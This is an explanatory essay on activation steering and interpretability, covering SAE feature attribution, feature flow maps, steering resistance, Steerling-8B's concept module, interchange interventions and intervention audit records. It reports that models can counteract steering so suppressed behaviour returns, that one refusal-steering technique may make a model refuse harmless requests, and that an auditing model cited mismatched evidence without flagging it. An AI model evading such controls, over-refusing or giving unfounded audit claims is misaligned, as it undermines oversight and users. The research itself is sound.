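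The estimate can also be badly wrong when the slope changes along the way, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out. Suppose a feature raises Y from −3 to 5, so that the probability of "refund" rises from 0.05 to 0.99. Removing the feature would raise the log-loss by 3.04. But at Y = 5 the probability is already so close to 1 that the slope is only 0.0067 per unit of Y, and the estimate is 8 × 0.0067 = 0.05. Strong steering could easily create this situation, and the amplified feature would then get a tiny score because it had pushed the probability so close to 1. Averaging the slope over several points between the two values reduces the error but takes more computation.

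### Matching features across layers

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, build their maps from the SAEs' weights alone. For a feature at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they find the decoder directions most similar to its own in three other SAEs, which cover the previous layer's output, the attention part and the feed-forward part. If the closest match is in the previous layer and the other two similarities are low, they infer that the feature was passed along. If only the feed-forward part has a close match, that part may have created the feature. They repeat the comparison layer by layer to build a flow graph from the start of the model to the end.

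A map that links features by the similarity of their directions can miss causal connections, because a layer can respond to one direction and write a completely different one. For example, amplifying Gemma 2's "primary" feature produces "school", and the directions for those two words need not be similar. If some layer turns one into the other, the map could miss the step that matters most. The map can also suggest a causal connection that doesn't exist. Two features in neighboring layers can have nearly identical directions while an attention head supplies the second from another token, so removing the first changes nothing. And because the map comes only from the weights, it is the same for every prompt and can't show which route produced the refund reply.

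Laptev and colleagues tested their matches causally by removing a matched feature at a single token and checking whether the target feature at the end of the layer switched off. Removing the most similar feature worked better than removing one picked at random from the five most similar, so the similarity carries causal information. Removing one matched feature weakened the target less when a second was also active. The target's activity also fell nonlinearly as they scaled its sources down. They interpret this as a sign that other pathways were still carrying the information.

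The tests left out target features that had no active match, so they show how reliable the map's links are but not how many links are missing. Each test covered only one layer (6, 12 or 18). Mueller's warning about chaining short causal steps applies to chaining these links across eleven layers.

The maps are still useful for steering. To keep Gemma from writing about scientific topics, Laptev and colleagues weakened related features in every layer up to a chosen one, and this worked better than weakening them in a single layer. One would expect this if later layers can restore a topic that was removed in only one layer. Amplifying a topic in many layers made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

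### When the model works against the intervention

In the small network, both paths push towards "refund". Suppose instead that 6d directly added 2.2 to Y and a later layer subtracted 0.8 in response. The total would still be 1.4 and the customer would get the same reply. If an engineer removed that subtraction, perhaps by accident while fixing something else, the intervention would have a much stronger effect. If the later layer subtracted 2.2, the intervention would have no visible effect, although a correct record would show it at full strength.

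A model can counteract an intervention. McKenzie and colleagues cite the Hydra effect, in which later layers silently compensate for an ablated one. Their own experiments studied a more visible kind of recovery, which they call endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while amplifying an unrelated feature at every token the model generated. For each feature, they set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A model sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again, even though the steering continued.

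Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer and improved it in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The rate was below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The largest model differs from the others in more than size, so the comparison can't show that size is the reason for its higher rate. The count also includes only corrections that a model states explicitly, so it could miss cases where a model gradually returned to the topic.

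McKenzie and colleagues then zeroed the 26 features they had selected by comparing matched and shuffled answers. The share of responses with more than one attempt fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead zeroed random features with similar activity, the share with a successful correction was 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new prompts, zeroing the 26 features reduced the rate of successful corrections, which was otherwise 5.0%, by 30 to 45%. These features evidently contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happened without them, so they are at most one part of the mechanism.

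Much of the altered feature's effect on the output passes through text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic words alone can therefore lead the model to correct itself, and it doesn't need to detect the added vector. An explanation that covered only the layers after the intervention would miss this, because the words the model produces are fed back to it as input.

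The text after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 successful episodes, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance, although the steering was still on. Steered text without any prefix scored 8.7, and steered text that followed an on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the improvement, and suggest that the wording of the correction or internal mechanisms might account for the rest. Selection may also contribute, since the 447 episodes were chosen because the model had improved its answer, while the continuations in the other two conditions were not selected for improvement.

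When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful corrections rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The same feature at the same strength can therefore have quite different results depending on a sentence in the prompt. Such recovery can also work against a safety measure, since a suppressed behavior can return even while engineers hold the targeted features at fixed values.

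### Steerling-8B

All the methods so far try to reconstruct a route inside a model that nobody designed to have a readable one. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It fills in masked tokens within a block instead of always writing the next token. The company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), details the model's distinctive part, a concept module between the last layer and the logits.

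The module splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of directions for labeled concepts, and u is a weighted sum of directions for concepts that the model found in training and that had no labels. The remainder ε is whatever is left. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, there are about 33,000 labeled concepts and about 100,000 discovered ones. In the final version, at most 32 of the first kind and 128 of the second contribute at each token. The last step of the model is linear, so the logit of a token y splits in the same way, with W_y as the list of weights for that token:

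logit(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

This split is exact, so if an engineer changes the strength of one concept at this point and holds the other terms fixed, the logits change by exactly the predicted amount. That is an advantage over the slope-based scores, but exactness alone guarantees little. Since ε is defined as h minus the other two parts, the three parts add up to h however badly the concepts fit. An ordinary SAE with its reconstruction error also gives an exact split. The technical paper acknowledges that a large remainder would leave the split exact but uninformative in practice. Steerling's claim to differ from an ordinary SAE rests on its training, which pushes the remainder to be small and ties one set of concepts to labels chosen in advance.

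The paper measures the remainder by adding up the absolute sizes of the three terms. Averaged over predictions, the two concept terms made up 0.876 of the total, leaving about an eighth in ε. A remainder of that size can still decide which word appears, as this invented case shows:

| Token | From concepts | From the remainder | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 4.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| "replacement" | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

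Concepts supply 88% of the logit for "refund", but without the remainder, ε, "replacement" would have the highest logit. Guide Labs kept ε because models without it performed noticeably worse in smaller trials.

The figure of 0.876 also includes the concepts without labels, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can understand. A labeled concept can also encode information that its label doesn't mention. The paper calls this concept leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would still be right even with an incomplete label. A language model rated how well the tokens promoted by a concept matched its label, and the average was 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

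The split covers only the final step. It shows which concepts contributed to "refund", but not how the earlier layers activated them, and the paper doesn't claim that every part of the model is understandable. This limit matters especially for steering, because Guide Labs' software normally adds the concept's direction at every layer from a chosen one onward, at the positions that are still masked, rather than editing the concept inside the module. The layers in between can then change other concepts and the remainder too, so the split no longer shows the whole route from the steered concept to the output.

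Steering worked poorly at first. In a test near the end of the main training run, it made the target concept more prominent than prompting did (1.07 against 0.91, out of 2), but the text quality was lower (0.97 against 1.59). The module never registered roughly a third of the less frequent concepts at any steering strength. An engineer could have correctly logged injecting one of these concepts even though the concept stayed near zero.

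Guide Labs then added short training phases in which the model had to activate an injected concept and favor words associated with it. In a trial that compared training with and without them, these phases raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14. But if a model has learned to activate a concept whenever someone injects its direction, seeing that concept active in the module is weaker evidence that it caused the rest of the text.

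Guide Labs' other publications make stronger claims than its technical paper. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design in which every prediction must go through concepts, without the remainder that the finished model has. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) says that harmful text can be traced to the training documents that shaped it. The technical paper describes the same function as a search for similar passages and explicitly does not claim that those passages influenced the output. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable and redraws its structure as a diagram, which does not test the measurements.

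Guide Labs also reports that controlling concepts cut harmful answers from 80% to 29% of test prompts, outperforming training on 10,000 corrective examples. That training used a LLaMA model rather than Steerling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. One of the concept-control techniques replaces the concept activations for a prompt with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". This could make the model refuse harmless requests just as readily, and the post doesn't include a test for this.

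## Does a successful intervention show how the model normally produces the behaviour?

When the shop's service amplified feature 4,217, the model became more likely to offer a refund. But the unsteered model offers refunds too, since it gives "refund" a probability of 0.20 at the same point in the reply. Tracing the route from 6d to the word doesn't show how the model produces the word when nobody intervenes, because it may normally take a different route.

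### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that are easy to run together. For the refund feature they would be:

| Claim | What it means for feature 4,217 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is more active when a refund is the topic | Its activity on new examples, with the layer and labels fixed beforehand |
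| Control | Amplifying it makes refund offers more likely | Steering, with the achieved value compared with ordinary values |
| Sufficiency | The value it has in ordinary refund replies is enough to produce an offer | Copying that value into a similar run that lacks an offer |
| Use | The unsteered model depends on it when it offers refunds | Taking the value away, or restoring it after an earlier change |

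The label on feature 4,217 is based on association, and the replays established control. Neither shows that the feature is sufficient for the behaviour or that the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour. One reason is that steering can push a feature outside its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. This may trigger calculations in later layers that ordinary values never trigger.

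### Interchange interventions

An engineer can stay within the natural range by borrowing a value from another run of the same model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call this an interchange intervention in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), and explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose someone thinks the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a location L, and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on 4, 5 and 6, save the activation at L, and write it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If they are right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that nothing later depends on L, and an output of 15 would suggest that L already holds the complete sum.

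If the network and the simple algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and every matched location, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. That means each step of the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the step or the part has the same effect on the answer. With single digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer could test them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so researchers report the share of tested swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

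A probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of activations, can't replace this test, because it might read x + y from L perfectly even if no later layer uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons and describes steering in the same mathematical terms. But an interchange uses a value that the model produced, while steering uses whatever strength the engineer picks.

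### Steering within and beyond the natural range

Che and Li tested two published features of Gemma 2 2B, which Ferrando and colleagues had found in 2025 by comparing names of basketball players, movies, cities and songs. One feature is more active on known names, meaning those about which the model answered at least two questions correctly. The other is more active on unknown names, about which the model got every question wrong. Che and Li studied abstention, which covers replies that express uncertainty, claim inability, decline to answer or dispute that the thing exists.

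The earlier findings held up. On 800 held-out names, the unknown-entity feature separated known from unknown with an AUC of 0.745. Adding its direction with a strength of 400, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0% on 400 questions about unknown names. (The string-matching rule from the original work would have counted 92.3% of the steered replies as abstentions, so the size of the effect depends partly on the scoring.)

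But the dot product of this feature's encoder and decoder directions is about 0.28, so a strength of 400 raises the pre-activation by about 113, from a median of 4.8 to almost 118. The highest value on 400 similar questions without any intervention was 31.7. Che and Li therefore set the feature to two different values, at the last token of the name only, and asked 400 new questions:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention | Change in points |
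|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of ordinary values | 38.5% | +1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 |

The interval for the ordinary value includes zero and is consistent with an effect of at most about four points. The extreme value had a clear effect, but it was much smaller than the 46 points from the published steering. That steering also altered the tokens after the name, which probably explains much of the difference.

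The known-entity feature failed a different test. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately when the prompt calls it "Battlefield Play4Free" rather than the rare name "BFP4F", and the common name also raises the feature's value. Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. When Che and Li copied the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, so the useful information was present at that token and layer. When they copied only the feature's value, accuracy changed by −0.2 points.

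The disappointing results could also mean that the method cannot detect effects at ordinary values. To check this, the researchers set a separately built refusal direction to the average value it has when the prompt tells the model to refuse. Refusals rose by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts.

### Installation, removal and rescue

The main experiments pair a comparison input c₀ with a target input c₁, on which the behavior is more likely. Here c₀ asks about a known name and c₁ about an unknown one. Z₀ and Z₁ are the feature's values on the two inputs, and Y(c, z) is the behavior on input c when the feature has value z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited runs:

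Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal does the reverse. Each result is a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue begins with an edit to an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behavior. The engineer leaves that edit in place, restores the feature's natural value further on, and measures how much of the behavior returns. With Y_U for the behavior after the early edit and Y_R for the behavior after the restoration,

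rescue = E[Y_R − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

Installation measures sufficiency. The larger of removal and rescue measures use, because either can reveal a dependence that the other misses.

The counts from Llama 3.1 8B show the arithmetic. Che and Li used a direction built from the average difference between known and unknown names, and 400 pairs of questions:

| Run | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
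| Known name, unedited | 120 |
| Known name with the unknown name's value | 280 |
| Unknown name, unedited | 299 |
| Unknown name with the known name's value | 287 |
| Unknown name, edited at layer 12 | 249 |
| The same, with the value restored at layer 15 | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 abstentions. Installation adds 160 abstentions, or 0.89 of that contrast, and removal takes away 12, or 0.07. The early edit reduces abstentions by 50 and the restoration brings back 13 of those, so rescue is 0.26.

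The same tests on other features and directions gave very different profiles:

| What the researchers changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.122 | 0.073 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.049 | 0.195 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 subject–verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |

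Setting the unknown-entity feature to its natural value transferred only about an eighth of the contrast. With 148 pairs, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the true figure could be zero or about a third. The published steering moved the feature about 25 times as far as the average difference of 4.6 between paired known and unknown names, which helps explain why steering looked so much stronger.

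The agreement features, which help Pythia choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses", gave a strong result. Che and Li tested them on nouns that nobody had used to find them, and copying their values reproduced almost the whole difference between singular and plural. Random sets of the same size and similar activity had an effect of at most 0.65 logits, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. This is good evidence for the set as a whole, but comparing it with a single entity feature would be unfair, because Che and Li wrote 147 values at the outputs of all six of Pythia's layers, and the last of these feeds directly into the logits.

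### Why installation and removal can disagree

The Llama direction was nearly sufficient, yet taking it away hardly mattered. In Gemma, taking it away mattered much more than installing it. Two simple rules can produce these opposite patterns. Suppose features A and B are both off for known names and on for unknown names, and the engineer changes only A:

| Rule | Installing A | Removing A |
|---|---|---|
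| The model abstains if A or B is on | 1 | 0 |
| The model abstains only if both are on | 0 | 1 |

The upper row is another case of overdetermination. The model uses A, but removing A gives 0 because its duplicate, B, is still on. Rescue can find such a feature because, after an early edit switches off both A and B, restoring A can bring the behavior back.

Duplication alone doesn't explain the Llama result, however. If the early edit had only switched off two copies of the same information, restoring one should have recovered nearly all the lost abstentions, but it recovered only about a quarter. The early edit may have changed something else that abstention requires. Later layers may also have compensated for the removal, as McKenzie and colleagues' restarts suggest they can. All the entity tests changed one token at one layer, although the model may spread the information over several.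 A low fraction therefore limits the evidence that the model uses the concept at that place, but doesn't show that the model ignores it.

### The update rule can change the verdict

The value requested for a feature doesn't determine what the software adds to the residual stream. For the agreement features, Che and Li compared two update rules using the same requested values. The decoder update clamps each feature by adding a multiple of its decoder direction, which leaves the usual gap between the requested value and the one the encoder then computes. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to the activation that brings each value the encoder computes to within 0.001 of the one requested.

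| | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the feature values, installation | 0.21 | 0.0000003 |
| Installation | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removal | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescue | 0.877 | 0.560 |
| Pairs with the right verb after installation | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |

The rule that matched the feature values almost perfectly did worse on installation and rescue, a difference that would not have shown up in a count of correct verbs alone. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the output of the SAE's encoder, so hitting a target in the encoder's units doesn't guarantee the right change to the model.

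The two rules can give very different updates, as they do for the refund feature. At the token "a" its pre-activation is −0.4, its value is 0, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions is 0.3. Suppose the engineer wants to install a value of 3, which the feature sometimes reaches on ordinary text. The decoder update adds 3d, and the encoder then computes −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. To make the encoder compute 3 by moving along d, the engineer has to add (3 + 0.4)/0.3, or about 11.3d. The feature would then have an ordinary value, but the activation would have moved nearly twice as far as it did in the disputed intervention, where the service added 6d. Che and Li made this kind of correction when they installed single Gemma features, moving the activation about 3.5 times as far as the plain decoder rule would.

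### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Values that are each ordinary can form a combination that the model never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center.

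They also built a small network in which steering gives the right answer by the wrong route. It computes three units from a state (a, b, c, d) and answers "A" if their sum is above zero, and "B" otherwise:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The steering direction is the average of the A states minus the average of the B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

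| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A. For the first B state, it works entirely through u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both cases as successes and might conclude that the network normally relies on u₃.

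The network is invented, so it shows that this can happen, not how often. In real models, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including reconstruction by an SAE, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that such a shift can be harmless, for instance if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. The same shift can also be harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so relying on a small set of test prompts is risky.

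Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a more general result, that steered activations almost surely match no prompt. The idea behind it is that a model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can reach only isolated points in a continuous space of activations. An added direction has zero probability of landing exactly on one of those points. The proof covers random directions and directions built from the average difference between two sets of prompts. It assumes that

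- the network's activation functions are smooth in a strict mathematical sense (real-analytic), as GELU and tanh are;
- the initial weights came from a random distribution that spreads over all possible values, and training took a finite number of steps;
- two activations match only if they are exactly equal.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to a real steered reply. An activation that missed a natural one by a billionth would count as unreachable, even though the model would behave the same. Real computers also round activations to a limited set of numbers, which the proof doesn't cover. Mishra and colleagues leave both near matches and rounding to future work. Their result does rule out the common practice of treating successful steering as proof that some prompt would put the model in the same internal state. The distance between a steered activation and ordinary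 ones has to be measured separately.

### Replacing a whole activation

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made that measurement for two models. Their prompts contained ten examples of a task followed by a query. For English-to-Spanish translation, a correct prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while a shuffled prompt puts the same words in the wrong pairs. A steering vector built from correct prompts can make the model translate correctly despite the shuffled examples.

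If the vector worked by recreating the activation that the model has on a correct prompt, then copying that activation into the shuffled run should work too. The vector should also still work after scaling down to the size of the natural difference between the two runs. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model, with verb tenses in Qwen at layer 7 and translation in Llama at layer 8. They measured how much each intervention favored the right answer over an alternative, as a fraction of the gain from copying the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one:

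| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Both predictions failed. The natural activation at one layer produced less than 2% of the reference gain, while the steering vectors produced more than half of it. At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

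The intervention in the first row must succeed, because it includes the last layer, where the model computes the logits from the copied vector. The reference is therefore the full difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt, and the second row is an installation test for a whole activation. That test may have failed because the shuffled examples remain at the earlier tokens, where later layers still read them. The task may also be represented at other tokens, or take shape only in later layers. Shih and colleagues picked one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so we can conclude little about steering in general from the results. They are still clear evidence that, in those settings, the vector doesn't work by recreating the natural activation at that layer.

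In another experiment they found an edit that did behave like a change to the model's own state. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the activation at the token for the current bit, without changing the text. If the model computes from the edited bit, its next answer must follow from both that bit and the next move. The answer changed when the next move changed, and it followed from both in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions.

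A push towards one particular answer couldn't pass that test, because the right answer depends on the move. The test requires a specially trained model and a task with known rules. A comparable test for the shop would need a feature such as "the customer has a receipt". Setting it to true should lead to a refund for a kettle, but not for goods the shop never takes back.

### When control is enough

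An engineer who only wants different behavior may not care how the unsteered model works. The shop can test its intervention on thousands of messages and keep it if the replies are good, whether or not the model normally uses feature 4,217. Grant and colleagues accept that large sets of test cases are enough for many practical projects. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, respond to the view that research on model internals is engineering and not causal science by saying that engineers can describe what they did without making causal claims.

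That defense is sound as long as nobody draws conclusions about the unsteered model. To predict refund offers by watching feature 4,217, the shop needs evidence that the feature's activity is associated with them. To prevent the offers by removing the feature, it needs to test removal, because success at amplifying the feature is a poor guide to what removing it will do. A manager who blames the feature for refunds the model offered before anyone steered it is claiming that the model was already using the feature to produce those offers.

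### Stating the assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before a measured effect can establish a particular causal claim. Lin and Liu argue that researchers who use words such as "mechanism" or "circuit" should disclose these assumptions, as economists do. They ask researchers to

1. state in the abstract whether they claim a cause or an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
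3. list the assumptions in the main text, with reasons and evidence;
4. give a test for each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu's audit of ten well-known papers found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. One person coded all ten papers, which were chosen deliberately, so the count can't show how common the problem is. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers either, but its two coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. Lin and Liu say that their proposal doesn't depend on these counts, and the argument for it is stronger than the audit. Steering a feature shows that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the SAE found the units the model itself uses.

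Suppose the shop's engineer claims that the model normally offers refunds by way of feature 4,217. The disclosure might look like this:

| Assumption | Test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The feature isn't an accident of one dictionary | Look for a matching direction in SAEs trained with other seeds | The claim covers only the direction d, not a unit of the model |
| The edit doesn't switch on parts that are silent in ordinary refund replies | Compare the later layers with unsteered replies that offer refunds | The result supports control only |
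| Nothing else carries the same information | Remove related features together, at several tokens and layers | Removal understates how much the model uses the concept |
| The probability of "refund" is a fair measure of an offer | Count offers in any wording | The claim covers one word |

The test for duplicates is the hardest to finish, because the engineer can remove only those that somebody has already found.

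## What can reviewers and affected people learn from such a record?

The shop's manager, a customer and a regulator may all want to read the same intervention record. The trace is enough if they only need to know which replies the engineer's change was applied to. To learn why the model wrote a certain reply, they also need the causal tests, though they may be tempted to accept a readable label instead.

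### Recall, rollback and approval

Suppose the shop discovers on Friday that its assistant has been promising refunds that the shop's policy excludes, and suspects the amplified feature 4,217. If the service stored the hash of the intervention record with each reply, searching for that hash finds every reply the model wrote with the feature amplified. This includes replies about opening hours and deliveries, which the intervention may also have changed. Searching for the word "refund" would miss these, along with any offer to "return your money".

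The list doesn't show which replies the intervention changed. Suppose it contains 1,000 complaints, 600 of which received a refund offer, and replays suggest that the unsteered model would have made about 450 offers. The intervention then added about 150 offers overall, but the trace doesn't show which ones. The shop can honour all 600, or replay them one by one.

To undo the intervention, the engineer deletes the entry that makes the service add 6d. The model's weights never changed, so the next reply in a new conversation comes from the original model. The engineer can check this by running stored prompts and comparing the results with unsteered outputs from before the change. Undoing an edit to the weights is harder, because the engineer needs a copy of the old weights or an exact record of the edit. Rollback can't remove text that the model has already written. If a customer's conversation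 contains a refund offer from Thursday, the service includes that offer in Friday's prompt, where it can still affect the next reply.

Records also let the shop compare versions. Suppose refund offers rose sharply on Tuesday, and the records for Monday and Tuesday differ only in the strength, which went from 4 to 6. The change in strength is an obvious possible cause, but a delivery of faulty kettles on the same day could also have increased refund offers. The engineer can isolate the effect of the strength by running Monday's messages at both 4 and 6.

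Finally, the log records who approved the change and when. In the earlier example of a hash chain, the engineer set the strength at 09:00 and the manager approved it at 09:20. If the service sent a steered reply at 09:10, nobody had approved the setting yet. The shop should also store what the manager saw, because a manager who saw only a label and a number had less chance to notice a problem than one who saw test results for other topics.

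All of these uses require accurate logging but no theory of what feature 4,217 represents, so they would work just as well if its label were missing or wrong.

### Internal evidence in audit reports

A reviewer who wants an explanation has to interpret the record, and a language model might do the first reading. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how evidence about a model's internals affects such a reading. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote audit reports on 60 passages from laws and policy documents in AGORA, a collection of documents on AI governance. Each report had to identify the issues, the people responsible and their obligations, and cite supporting evidence for each finding.

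Yoo kept the passage, the instructions and the auditor the same and varied only the evidence, in ten conditions that produced 600 reports. In one condition the auditor had just the passage. In another it also had "surface evidence", up to five sentences that a program had picked from the passage because they contained words such as "risk" or "compliance". The internal evidence came from running Gemma 2 2B on the passage, and it was of four kinds:

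- active SAE features with their labels;
- the logit lens's top tokens for intermediate activations;
- steering results;
- short descriptions of what the activations might mean, derived from the SAE labels.

Four conditions each supplied one kind of evidence, one supplied unreviewed automatic labels, and one supplied all four kinds together. A hybrid condition supplied all four kinds plus the surface evidence. In the last condition, a control, the auditor received all four kinds of evidence from a different passage without being told.

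The auditor cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence per report with surface evidence and 10.13 with the combined package. It still cited 9.65 when the package came from the wrong passage. Much of the increase probably came from the amount of material, since surface packages averaged 3.27 entries and combined packages averaged 19.70. The auditor cited internal evidence less often than surface evidence, relative to how much of each was available.

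Five human reviewers contributed to the scoring. Before seeing any reports, they wrote a reference answer for each passage. They then scored 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding measures whether the main claims are tied to the passage's text. Misuse covers exaggerating the evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

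| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone left correctness almost unchanged, but grounding was lower than with surface evidence in 53 of 60 cases. The difference in grounding is partly a result of the design, because surface evidence consists of sentences from the passage, so an auditor that cites it is already quoting the text.

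Reports with the hybrid package were more useful than those with surface evidence in 17 cases, equally useful in 40 and less useful in 3, but misuse was higher in all 60. The hybrid package had seven times as many entries as the surface package, so the gain in usefulness could come from the quantity or variety of evidence. Yoo calls the result a promising sign for the design and doesn't claim to have shown why the package helped.

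When the evidence came from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. One of these reports covered a Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms. The auditor correctly found a duty of confidentiality but supported it with evidence about transparency from another passage. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problem. Only 3 of the 39 reports mentioned that the evidence was weak.

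The figure of 39 is less precise than it looks because it depends on the correctness scores, the measure on which reviewers agreed least. All 60 reports in this condition scored 5 for misuse, so 39 is the number that scored 4 for correctness (none scored 5). When two reviewers scored the same reports for 20 passages, their weighted kappa was 0.25 for correctness and 0.88 for misuse, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact count, because the auditor cited mismatched evidence about as freely as real evidence.

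The kinds of evidence it cited are especially relevant to intervention records. In the combined condition, the auditor cited 93.2% of the available SAE entries, which have readable labels, and in the mismatched condition 95.9%. It cited only 3.1% of the steering entries. These are the closest to an intervention record, because each one reports what happened when Yoo's software altered an activation by the rule

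h' = h + 0.35 |h| v

where v is a direction of length 1 that contrasts text about obligations with background text, and |h| is the length of the activation. An entry lists the most likely next tokens before and after the change and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The auditor therefore made the most use of the labels, which describe what activates a feature, and largely ignored the measured effects of a change.

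Yoo also ran a causal test on Gemma that the auditor never saw. It used short multiple-choice questions about whether a text imposes an obligation and about who holds authority. Yoo copied activations from a correct version of each question into a corrupted version and measured how much of the preference for the right answer returned. For obligations, copying the activation at the last token of the prompt restored about 20% at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, and both passed a threshold based on random locations. Nothing passed that threshold for authority. The result for obligations disappeared when Yoo rephrased the prompt. Each of these results also rests on only six pairs of questions, which is very little causal support compared with the dozens of labels and token lists that the auditor could cite.

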